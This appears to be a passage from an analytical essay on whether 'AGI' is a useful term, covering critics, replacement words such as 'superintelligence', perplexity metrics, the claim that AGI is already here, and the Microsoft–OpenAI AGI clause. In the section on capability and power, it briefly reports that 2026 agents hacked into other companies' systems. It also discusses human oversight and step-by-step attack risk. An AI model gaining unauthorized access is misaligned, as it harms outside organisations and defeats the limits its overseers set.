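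The analogy is a good reply to people who think the word never meant anything, such as the critic quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues who called AGI "an emperor with no clothes". It is a weaker reply to Toner, who agrees that AGI used to be a useful direction but argues that a driver who has reached the outskirts needs an address. The analogy also assumes that there is one London. If abilities that people expected to find together are far apart, the early signs may have pointed to several towns that looked like one because they lay in the same direction.

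### A milestone that changes no decision

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in May 2025, after the release of o3 had revived the argument about whether AGI already existed. They accept that a more competent version of o3 might well count as AGI on some definitions. It would be superhuman at chess, for example, because it would download and run a chess program, even though language models themselves play chess badly. But they argue that if a company declared it had built AGI, nobody would have a reason to act differently, because the declaration would not help businesses plan or help policymakers decide how to react and which safety measures are needed.

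Some of these researchers contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because everyone could see whether it had exploded, and because its use immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect neither to be true of AGI, so a government that launched a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would not know when it had finished or how much more to spend.

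They sort definitions of AGI into three types and find a serious flaw in each.

Some definitions concern a system's impact on the world, like the one in OpenAI's Charter about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor find these the most interesting, but they think treating impact as a property of the system is a category error. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they say it should not. No laboratory test could settle that, so people would find out whether a system met the definition only after it had spread through the economy.

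Other definitions concern a system's internals, such as whether it plans, learns and understands causes as people do. Researchers can't easily observe this, so they test behaviour instead, as in the Turing test. Developers then build systems that pass the tests without humanlike internals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform the economy long before it is humanlike in every respect, so by the time a system met such a definition, it would be too late to warn anyone.

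The most common type concerns *behaviour* in controlled settings, usually measured by benchmark scores. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus has a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science. Developers can train systems to do well on such tests without making them useful. In 2025 there was still no useful AI agent for booking travel, which most people find trivial.

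The objection to impact definitions goes a little too far, because people can learn about impact job by job, and not only in retrospect. A firm can try a system on one job in one office before anyone else adopts it, even though it may be impossible to test in advance whether the system will outperform people at most work. The insurer that sampled 300 complaints learned something about its model's impact without waiting for the whole industry, although such trials don't settle whether a system is AGI.

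The claim that AGI would change no decision also depends on how slowly AI spreads. If a system could really do most paid work better than people, a student choosing a career would want to know, unless employers were going to take 40 years to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect it to take decades. Electricity, computing and the internet all took that long, because people had to develop products, train workers, reorganise firms and write new laws. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent a year, and they think the remarkable thing about it was how long it lasted. (At 3 per cent, an economy more than quadruples in 50 years.)

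There is some evidence of such bottlenecks in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but releases of software by only 30 per cent. Numbers like these would result if AI sped up one part of the work and left the rest alone. Suppose that writing code accounts for 36 per cent of the time it takes to produce a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Releases would then come out this many times as often:

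$$\frac{1}{0.64+0.36/2.8}\approx1.30$$

Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56 per cent, because the other 64 per cent of the work would remain. The true shares may be quite different, since 180 per cent is the largest effect rather than the average, and some of the extra code may have had little value. The finding supports the idea that output lags behind capability, but it is weak evidence that the lag lasts for decades. A 30 per cent rise in releases would be rapid by the standards of electricity. Adoption is also easier in software, because programmers can start using a new tool without rebuilding a factory.

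Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is about catastrophic risk. They distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. Their example is the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It begins with capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. It then lists things people would have to allow the system to do, such as acting on the internet, giving directions to humans and ordering materials. A model that drafts payments for a clerk to approve may be as capable as one that sends the money itself, but it has less power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under human oversight however capable it becomes, and that businesses will have strong reasons to do so. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems,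 as Hindustan Times reports in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. These incidents imply that people can decide how much power a system should have and still fail to enforce that limit.

The distinction is still useful for a chess program or a translator, but it is much less clear for a skill like hacking, which partly consists of gaining unauthorized access. A safety team would therefore want to know about that skill specifically, and a declaration of AGI might not include it.

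Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong about one kind of sudden change, in which AI systems improve AI research so much that progress speeds up without limit. They want early warning systems for this. They point out that a system could be AGI and still be far from such self-improvement, or be close to it without being AGI. Their position here is similar to that of Toner, whose first suggested milestone is automated AI research.

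### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues presented their case at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

- The *illusion of consensus* arises when a shared word makes people think they share a goal. News articles and marketing, for example, often repeat claims about AGI without asking what the speaker meant.
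- *Supercharging bad science* means using vague concepts that make weak experiments look impressive. In one case, researchers took a model's ability to link specific objects to a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without showing that this had much to do with imagination in people.
- *Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. Some psychologists, for instance, prefer a statistical definition of intelligence precisely because cultures disagree about which abilities count.
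- The *goal lottery* occurs when luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal that lacks good support. AI researchers neglected deep learning, the basis of today's language models, for decades while the industry bet heavily on expert systems, which applied rules written by hand.
- *Generality debt* builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. If a company advertises a system that can learn and act in any environment, engineers can't test it under its normal operating conditions, because it has none.
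- *Normalized exclusion* means leaving affected people and other disciplines out of the decisions. Image-recognition software from large companies mislabelled Black people as gorillas, and the problem was still occurring more than eight years after it came to light.

The examples show that these problems exist, but not all of them show that the word "AGI" contributes much. Image labelling is a very narrow use of AI, and the neglect of deep learning began long before most researchers had heard of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say only that AGI makes the traps worse, and they give reasons to expect this, such as the huge computing costs that keep most universities from competing. They don't compare papers that aim at AGI with similar papers that don't, which would be better evidence. Such a comparison could show, for instance, whether papers that aim at AGI define their terms less often.

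Their case is strongest on generality. They list eight things researchers have meant by the word, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it accepts, and whether it can handle data that was not in its training set. A laboratory trying to make its model "more general" could work for a year on accepting more kinds of data while its funders expect better performance on unseen data.

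Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better. They credit Morris and colleagues with doing this well by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and they concede that they cannot rule out other successes. But they would prefer the field to have many specific goals, and they think people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one grand aim for the whole field. They also think the term has so many cultural associations that a careful definition won't stop people from projecting utopias and catastrophes onto it.

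Some researchers who want the term dropped propose "supporting and benefiting human beings" as the goal if the field must have a single one. This is no more precise than AGI, and people have been arguing for much longer about what benefits human beings. They might accept that, since they want the disagreement about values to happen in the open. But their proposal suggests that they object more to a vague goal sounding technical than to its being vague.

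### Company leaders

Several people who run AI companies have also criticized the term. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About ‘AGI’?* collects their remarks. Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". Dario Amodei has "always disliked" it, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, calls it "outdated". Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, described it as marketing "hypnosis". Satya Nadella of Microsoft, whose contract with OpenAI contained a definition of AGI, objected more to the claims than to the word, calling it "benchmark hacking" for any company to declare that it had reached AGI.

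Gizmodo gives two possible motives for dropping the term. The companies say their ambitions have outgrown it. Gizmodo thinks a simpler explanation is that language models can't reach AGI and the companies would like people to forget the promise. That explanation looked more plausible in early 2026 than it has since September, when OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as a sign of AGI. A company that wanted people to forget the promise would be unlikely to do that. OpenAI also still uses the term in *our principles*, where it expects to work with "other AGI efforts" on safety.

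Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted the opposite pressure. They thought companies would have enormous incentives to declare some system AGI, because their valuations might partly depend on having promised it. Both pressures may be real, since a vague word suits a company that wants to announce a success as well as one that wants to put off a deadline. A chief executive's opinion of the word is therefore poor evidence about whether it is useful.

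### Do replacement words do any better?

Yudkowsky warned against replacing a forbidden word with a new one, and "superintelligence" has been a test of that warning. Toner recommended it, with reservations, as a word for AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways. She expected it to be useful because it described something very different from existing systems, as AGI once had. The two words had never been entirely separate. In 2023, The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop* introduced AGI as "also known as superintelligence".

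On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US government agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He had complained a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order's full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines that as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This definition probably includes spam filters, which are among the narrow systems that people coined "AGI" to exclude.

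The order also required officials to propose a new definition within 60 days. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says that the order changes no statute and that only Congress can alter the legal definition.

Members of Congress were using "superintelligence" differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill they introduced that same month, includes under "artificial superintelligence" any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is very close to several definitions of AGI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, which is a higher bar.

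These meanings give different answers for the same two systems:

| Who is using the word | Does a spam filter count? | Does a system count if it equals people at a broad range of tasks but does not exceed them? |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | No | No |
| The executive order | Probably | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar | No | Yes |

Toner may still be right that the original idea of superintelligence is far enough from existing systems to be a useful direction. But politicians wanted the word for its associations, and they could redefine it within months despite that distance. A reader who commented on her essay had already complained of misleading definitions of superintelligence. Her more specific milestones, such as AI that needs no people to supply its energy or chips, are probably safer, if only because they are harder to use as slogans.

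OpenAI has tried a different way out, which is to attach a number to the idea. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He thinks it could become "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Researchers usually report its logarithm:

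$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

N is the number of tokens in a test text that the model did not see in training, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower L means better predictions. Raising e to the power −L gives the geometric mean of those probabilities, which is easier to picture. The last column below uses natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure.

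| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

This is far more precise than "superintelligence", but it isn't clear that it measures general intelligence. OpenAI's test text is its own internal code. Pachocki himself notes other weaknesses, including that companies use different test texts and training data, and that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses improvements made after basic training, such as step-by-step reasoning, which he says has drastically increased what models can do. He adds that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

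Omitting later training makes a large difference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Within that period, OpenAI's models more than doubled their score on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, so one measure of general intelligence shows little progress where another shows rapid progress.

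A week after Pachocki's post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made perplexity part of a policy proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using it, alongside other evaluations, to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It doesn't define superintelligence or explain how to place people on the same scale, and a log-perplexity of 0.70 doesn't by itself show how far a model is above or below them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief raises the more basic objection that different companies' scores are not directly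 comparable.

Part of the proposal passes the elimination test anyway. Without the words "smart" and "superintelligence", it still calls on companies not to exceed an agreed score until they can show that people can monitor what the models do. Companies could argue about the score and the proof, and an inspector could check both if everyone used the same test text. The phrase "relative to people" fails the test because it needs a comparison between human and machine intelligence that perplexity doesn't provide.

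## Why can other researchers not set the term aside?

Some researchers can't set general intelligence aside because it is the subject of their claims. An accountant can test a model on last month's invoices without deciding whether it is AGI. But someone who claims that AGI already exists, or that language models will never lead to it, can't suspend judgement on AGI without giving up the claim. They may still be able to state it without the word. In Chalmers's elimination test, people stop using a disputed word and see whether they can still state their disagreement. How much can be restated this way ranges from a great deal for some of these claims to rather little for others.

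### The claim that AGI is already here

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that that year's leading models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, though it was far slower and less reliable than today's computers. The models covered almost any topic people had written about online, did many kinds of task, worked in dozens of languages, and could in principle handle images and sound as well as text. They could also follow instructions for tasks that nobody had trained them to do. For example, a user could ask for "equiantonyms" and explain that these are pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". By contrast, an older program like MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections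 in the 1970s, did only what its engineers had planned.

Without the term AGI, this becomes the claim that the models could competently do almost any information task that people can do, if someone could put it into words and score the answer. GPT-4's low scores for mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests suggest that the claim was too strong. A weaker version, that the models could attempt almost anything with mixed results, is much harder to deny. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus placed the original claim in a long line of premature ones, going back to Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

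Four researchers at the University of California San Diego made a more detailed case in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature, argue roughly as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Any exact threshold is arbitrary, but there are clear cases. People have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.
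2. Individual people have it although none of them knows everything or can do everything. A machine therefore doesn't need to be perfect or superhuman either.
3. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same evidence should count for machines.
4. Leading language models can hold an ordinary conversation, and they can also do expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. They haven't made revolutionary scientific discoveries, but very few people do.
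5. The things these models lack, such as a body, goals of their own and the ability to learn from a few examples, are not necessary for general intelligence.

They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too. Erika Johnson, who described the argument for their university, mentions a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

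### Replies to the Nature argument

Critics have attacked all five steps, many of them in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Several of their objections are mostly about the term "artificial general intelligence".

Will Conner, for instance, thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form and pursue new goals, and complains that Chen and colleagues hardly argue against this. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and they accept that present models don't form independent goals. The two sides therefore agree about what the models do but disagree about whether that is enough for general intelligence.

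Elisa Freschi objects that a child learns language from vastly less data than a model needs. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who took a single year. This is true of chess skill, but not of intelligence as Chollet defines it. Freschi's objection still leaves the factual question of how well models perform on subjects with little training data.

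Daniel Story notices that Chen and colleagues' definition shifts. It starts with almost all human cognitive tasks, some of which involve controlling a body, yet they call it biased to require a body. They could answer that "almost all" allows exceptions, but they would then need to say which tasks are exceptions and why. Kenny Easwaran questions the assumption that people have general intelligence. Gopnik denies that they do, and if she is right, we learn very little about models from the conclusion that they have it "insofar as" people do.

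Other critics reject the idea that behaviour is enough for intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces that idea to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises an old counterexample, a table that lists a suitable reply to every message anyone could type. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, since a 30-key keyboard allows more than 10^738 messages of 500 characters and the visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin doesn't think this matters, because the example is meant to show that giving good answers is not, by definition, the same as being intelligent.

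That is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but behaviour could still be strong evidence of intelligence. Maudlin replies that the strength of the evidence depends on what else we know. We can identify a pear in a grocer's shop at a glance, unless we learn that a large team has been making imitation pears. Likewise, someone who knows that engineers built a model to produce humanlike text should be less impressed when it does. This seems right, though it only weakens the evidence. An imitation that also tasted like a pear, rotted like one and contained seeds would be hard to dismiss, and a model that solves many kinds of unfamiliar problem is hard to dismiss for a similar reason.

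In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) goes further and argues that nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, whereas engineers know that language models work by statistical prediction. On this view, prediction explains what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. Vannacci would accept a claim of AGI only if a system behaved in ways that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain. No machine seems able to meet that standard, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. Fully explaining a calculator's circuits doesn't show that it isn't adding. Knowing how engineers trained a model also doesn't reveal how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego researchers, says that "we do not understand why we were successful".

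Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the most substantial reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which expands on a short letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). They argue that developers train models to do well on tests and that the models then do worse in real settings that differ only slightly from those tests. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. If that pattern is general, a model could match people on a test with clear answers but be much less safe to rely on when the right answer is "I don't know".

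Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but slow adoption could keep that figure low even if the models were very capable. Their statement that models struggle with long tasks is also out of date, at least for self-contained software work, where METR's 50 per cent time horizons had passed 11 hours by June 2026. They accuse others of redefining AGI in economic terms, but the earliest known definition, Gubrud's in 1997, was already partly about doing people's work.

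*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, answers the question in the Nature comment's title with both yes and no, depending on the sense, because human-level intelligence is a mix of different abilities. This fairly describes the part of the dispute that is about words. But even if nobody used the term, Quattrociocchi and his co-authors would still expect models to fail where Chen and colleagues would presumably expect them to succeed. Maudlin could agree with Chen and colleagues about every answer a model will ever give and still disagree about whether it produces those answers in anything like the way people do.

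The term "general intelligence" also matters to Chen and colleagues because they want it to change how people regard machines, much as calling an act "torture" changes how people regard the act. A list of exam results probably wouldn't have that effect. They compare the arrival of these machines to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, and conclude that people should rethink their own standing.

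### The claim that language models can't get there

Marcus also makes the more ambitious claim that language models alone will not lead to AGI. He allows that neural networks may be part of the solution, but thinks robust AI also needs machinery for manipulating symbols, like that of older AI programs that applied explicit rules. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is just as doubtful about language models, but because he thinks text can't teach a system enough about the physical world.

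Both of them treat a deployed product's mistakes as evidence about the whole approach used to build it. When a law firm's model invents a court case, the firm needs to know how often this happens and whether its staff will notice. Marcus wants to know whether more training of the same kind could ever stop it. The firm can ignore his question when deciding whether to renew its subscription, but someone investing in language models for the next ten years has to consider it.

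Agüera y Arcas and Norvig divide such criticism into two kinds. They reject prescriptive criticism, the claim that a system doesn't count as AGI unless its makers built it in a certain way, whatever tests it passes. They welcome empirical criticism, the claim that a certain way of building AI won't work, provided that a system can refute it by passing a well-made test. Marcus's thesis is largely empirical, and it does well in the elimination test. He can claim that predicting text, however much of it, will not by itself produce a system that reasons reliably about unfamiliar problems, and his opponents can deny this, without either side using the term AGI.

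They do need to agree beforehand on what "by itself" means, including which tools the system may use. A deployed model can write a short program, run it and use the result, and running a program is symbol manipulation. If such a system solved every problem Marcus set, his opponents would say that a language model had done it, and he could say that it needed the symbolic tool he had always recommended.

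Which failures they count also matters. GPT-4 was poor at mathematics, but GPT-5 got full marks for it on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, so GPT-4's failure turned out to be weak evidence against the approach. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A failure that persists while nearly everything else improves is better evidence of a basic flaw, though it could also mean that developers were working on other things.

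Successes can mislead too. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors recall a 1964 experiment in which researchers trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons could do this even with photographs they had never seen, but few would conclude that the birds could reason flexibly about people.

### Research that aims at AGI

A laboratory trying to build AGI needs a way to tell whether it is getting closer. This is why Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed profiling a system on ten mental faculties and comparing it with a sample of adults. They complain that without an agreed measure, people overhype and underestimate existing systems, and governments struggle to make rules.

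Burnell and colleagues want each test to isolate one faculty. Each faculty needs several tests in different formats, because the format can raise or lower a score. Some of the tasks should be easy for people, since those are sometimes the hardest for AI. Researchers would also have to consider the tools a system uses. If it can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. To get the missing tests written, Burnell's team launched a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.

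Capability profiles cover only what a system can do and, by design, leave out how it does it. Maudlin could therefore accept that a system had a perfect profile and still deny that it was intelligent. Even so, the profile would be useful to him as a record of the behaviour that needs explaining.

Nearly everything in the proposal can be stated without the term "AGI". For example, "This system plans better than 60 per cent of adults" is a complete claim once the tests and conditions are stated. The proposal's goal is harder to remove, because it explains the choice of faculties. A translation company has no reason to test whether a model can ignore a distracting noise, but Burnell and colleagues do, because they want to know whether a system has the full range of human abilities. They could give that goal another name, but they would still need it to justify their list of ten faculties.

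*Beyond the Turing Test*, from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes an article in Science that proposes testing whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, instead of treating progress as a series of steps towards human level. This approach can coexist with that of Burnell and colleagues, who say their cognitive tests are no substitute for trying a system on the work it will do. They suggest using job-specific trials to decide whether to deploy a system, and the cognitive tests to help explain why it fails.

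### Risks that depend on generality

Morris and colleagues think the concept of AGI is worth keeping partly because people use it to discuss risks. One argument about these risks is that people can block a harmful plan as long as the system carrying it out needs their help with at least one step. A system with a wide enough range of abilities would need no help, so the danger could rise sharply when a system gains the last ability it needs, even if that improvement is small.

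Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give a reason to doubt sudden jumps of this kind. In five-digit arithmetic, the apparent jump comes from the way the test is scored. Small models get every problem wrong and models above a certain size get most of them right, but other researchers have pointed out that the improvement is gradual if the test includes easier problems and gives credit for each correct digit.

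That is reassuring only if partial success is harmless and complete success is not much worse. Suppose for simplicity that each step of a 32-step attack, like the simulated one AISI uses, has the same chance p of success, and that one failure ends the attack. The chance of completing the attack is then p^32, which rises from about 3 per cent to about 72 per cent when p rises from 0.90 to 0.99. An all-or-nothing score jumps here because the chance of completing the attack really does rise sharply.

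None of this requires the term AGI. AISI can report whether a model completes all 32 steps without human help, even though the same model might be hopeless at music. An argument about dangers that nobody has thought of is harder to state in terms of specific tasks. Safety teams test for hacking and biological weapons because people have already identified those dangers. If a system can pick up almost any skill from a description, no list of tests will cover everything it might learn to do. This ability is close to what many people mean by general intelligence, so the argument relies on much of the idea even if it avoids the term. But it doesn't require the system to match people at everything, and there is no particular reason to expect a system to become dangerous just when it meets any existing definition of AGI.

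### Will people ever agree?

Models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, but people kept arguing about whether they were AGI. Lasting disagreement is normal for what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. He argued that competent speakers will always disagree about how to apply them, because applying them involves judging what is valuable as well as describing the facts. Two people can agree about every detail of a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about voting and the other about minority rights.

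*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that AGI has several of the features Gallie listed for essentially contested concepts. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, it has many parts, new cases can change its meaning, and rival users know that others use it differently. The paper leaves open whether all sides recognise a shared example, which is another of Gallie's conditions. Human beings are the obvious candidate, but Gopnik would not accept even them. If AGI is an essentially contested concept, better evidence about what models can do will not end the argument.

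Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication gives more reason for hope. Explication means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a purpose, as scientists did when they replaced "warm" with temperature. A good replacement stays reasonably similar to the old concept, is exact, leads to useful results and is as simple as possible. It is judged by how well it serves its purpose rather than by whether it is true. Carnap's approach suggests that people who share a purpose could agree on a definition of AGI for that purpose. A forecaster might want a definition tied to a measurable trend. A regulator worried about disasters might want one that gives early warning, even with some false alarms. That definition would be a poor choice for a court deciding a dispute over money.

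Gallie and Carnap could both be right. In 2006 astronomers adopted, by vote, a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. They now share a definition for their work, although some people still think Pluto is a planet. The continued argument about AGI fits Gallie's account but is weak evidence for it, because no institution has had the authority to hold a similar vote.

### A procedure for judging arrival claims

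The same paper, a June 2026 preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes a procedure called DAF-AGI for deciding whether a definition is fit to support public verdicts. It rates a definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- *Testability*: whether competent evaluators could carry out a test and agree on the result.
- *Generality*: whether the definition requires breadth, either across areas fixed in advance or through success at unfamiliar tasks.
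- *Autonomy*: whether it states if a system must act on its own initiative. Either answer earns a high rating, and silence earns a low one.
- *Comparison*: whether it says precisely whom or what the system has to match.
- *Stability*: whether the same rule gives comparable results over time, so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing a result.

The procedure never combines the ratings into a total. It adds a governance audit, which records who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the definition. The audit has no score, because an author with an interest in the outcome can still be right. OpenAI, for example, could gain both from announcing AGI and from postponing it, and its Charter names nobody to certify the result. ARC Prize runs its tests publicly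 and numbers each version, but keeps considerable control over the tasks.

These are the ratings for five families of definition:

| Family | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing most paid work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
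| Levels of depth and breadth (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones also considers the view that no single definition is possible or desirable. This view gets a low rating for testability and no rating for the other criteria, because it offers no threshold to assess.

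The preprint then applies the procedure to the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could hold only under the first family of definitions, and only if everyone accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough and the evidence of superiority held up. The systems rank as "Emerging" on Morris and colleagues' levels. They don't qualify under the psychological or learning tests either, and whether they meet the economic definition can't be determined without evidence that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard, which makes the claim sound strong, but they require a system to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, not just on "many" tasks.

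This result is less independent than it looks, because Aguilera Briones wrote both the claim, as a composite of arguments people made between 2023 and 2025, and the version of the first definition that received four low ratings. A more careful version might have done better. For instance, Chen and colleagues state in their comment that autonomy isn't required, which should earn a high rating on that criterion, although their refusal to set an exact threshold would count against the definition on testability. The evidence is also old. The preprint cites a best score of 24 per cent in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, but by July 2026 ARC Prize was reporting 92.5 per cent.

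One person chose the definitions, did all the scoring and ran the demonstration. Nobody has checked whether other evaluators would give the same ratings, and no institution has used the procedure. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and calls the result a plausibility argument, not a validation. Aguilera Briones also argues in the preprint that countries that import definitions of AI from foreign companies need to be able to dispute, certify and revise them, and calls this ability "definitional sovereignty". The preprint includes a disclosure that this conclusion would benefit the author's own research programme.

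In the preprint's final section, Aguilera Briones argues that researchers must define AGI first only when something depends on whether a system is AGI, such as an announcement that AGI has arrived or a contract that changes when it does. This claim is much narrower than the title, which suggests that researchers must settle the definition before they can make AI safe. The preprint explicitly exempts research on deceptive behaviour, human oversight, capability tests and thresholds for catastrophic abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore need to choose a definition before anyone can check their conclusion, while AISI could count the completed steps of an attack without one.

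## Which contracts, laws and forecasts depend on a definition?

For nearly seven years, the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, one of the largest in the technology industry, depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft's licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so a declaration that a model was AGI could have ended Microsoft's access. At least twice, the companies changed how they would decide whether OpenAI had built AGI. They eventually replaced that condition with dates.

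### Microsoft's licence

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion and the use of its computers. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's announcement, which offered Microsoft "some of our pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI needed money but was still essentially a research organisation, and it wanted to keep AGI itself out of commercial hands. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that giving up AGI was probably an easy concession for Microsoft at the time.

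By November 2023, OpenAI had stated on its website that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had attained AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported that Microsoft's licences would not cover any system the board judged to be AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found the arrangement unusual but saw no legal obstacle to it. However, he foresaw a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission, because that mission could conflict with Microsoft's interest in profit.

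At this stage, the clause needed a definition that would separate the products Microsoft could sell from those it couldn't. The Charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work but provides no test for this, so in practice the board would have had to use its own judgment. That would have let the side that stood to gain from the decision make it. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early, based on one impressive model (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*).

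In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given to investors, that the companies had privately agreed on a more measurable criterion in 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as a condition on top of outperforming people at most commercially valuable work.

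OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and the profit test made it unlikely that Microsoft would lose its licence before OpenAI could pay those returns in full. The test wasn't meant to be a theory of intelligence, and it would be an absurd one, because two companies could own identical models and either might make $100 billion if it had no competitors, while a price war between them could leave both far short. The test was also open to dispute, because "the ability to generate" profits is a prediction and not a figure from the accounts. OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029, so a dispute was probably some way off.

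### An expert panel, then fixed dates

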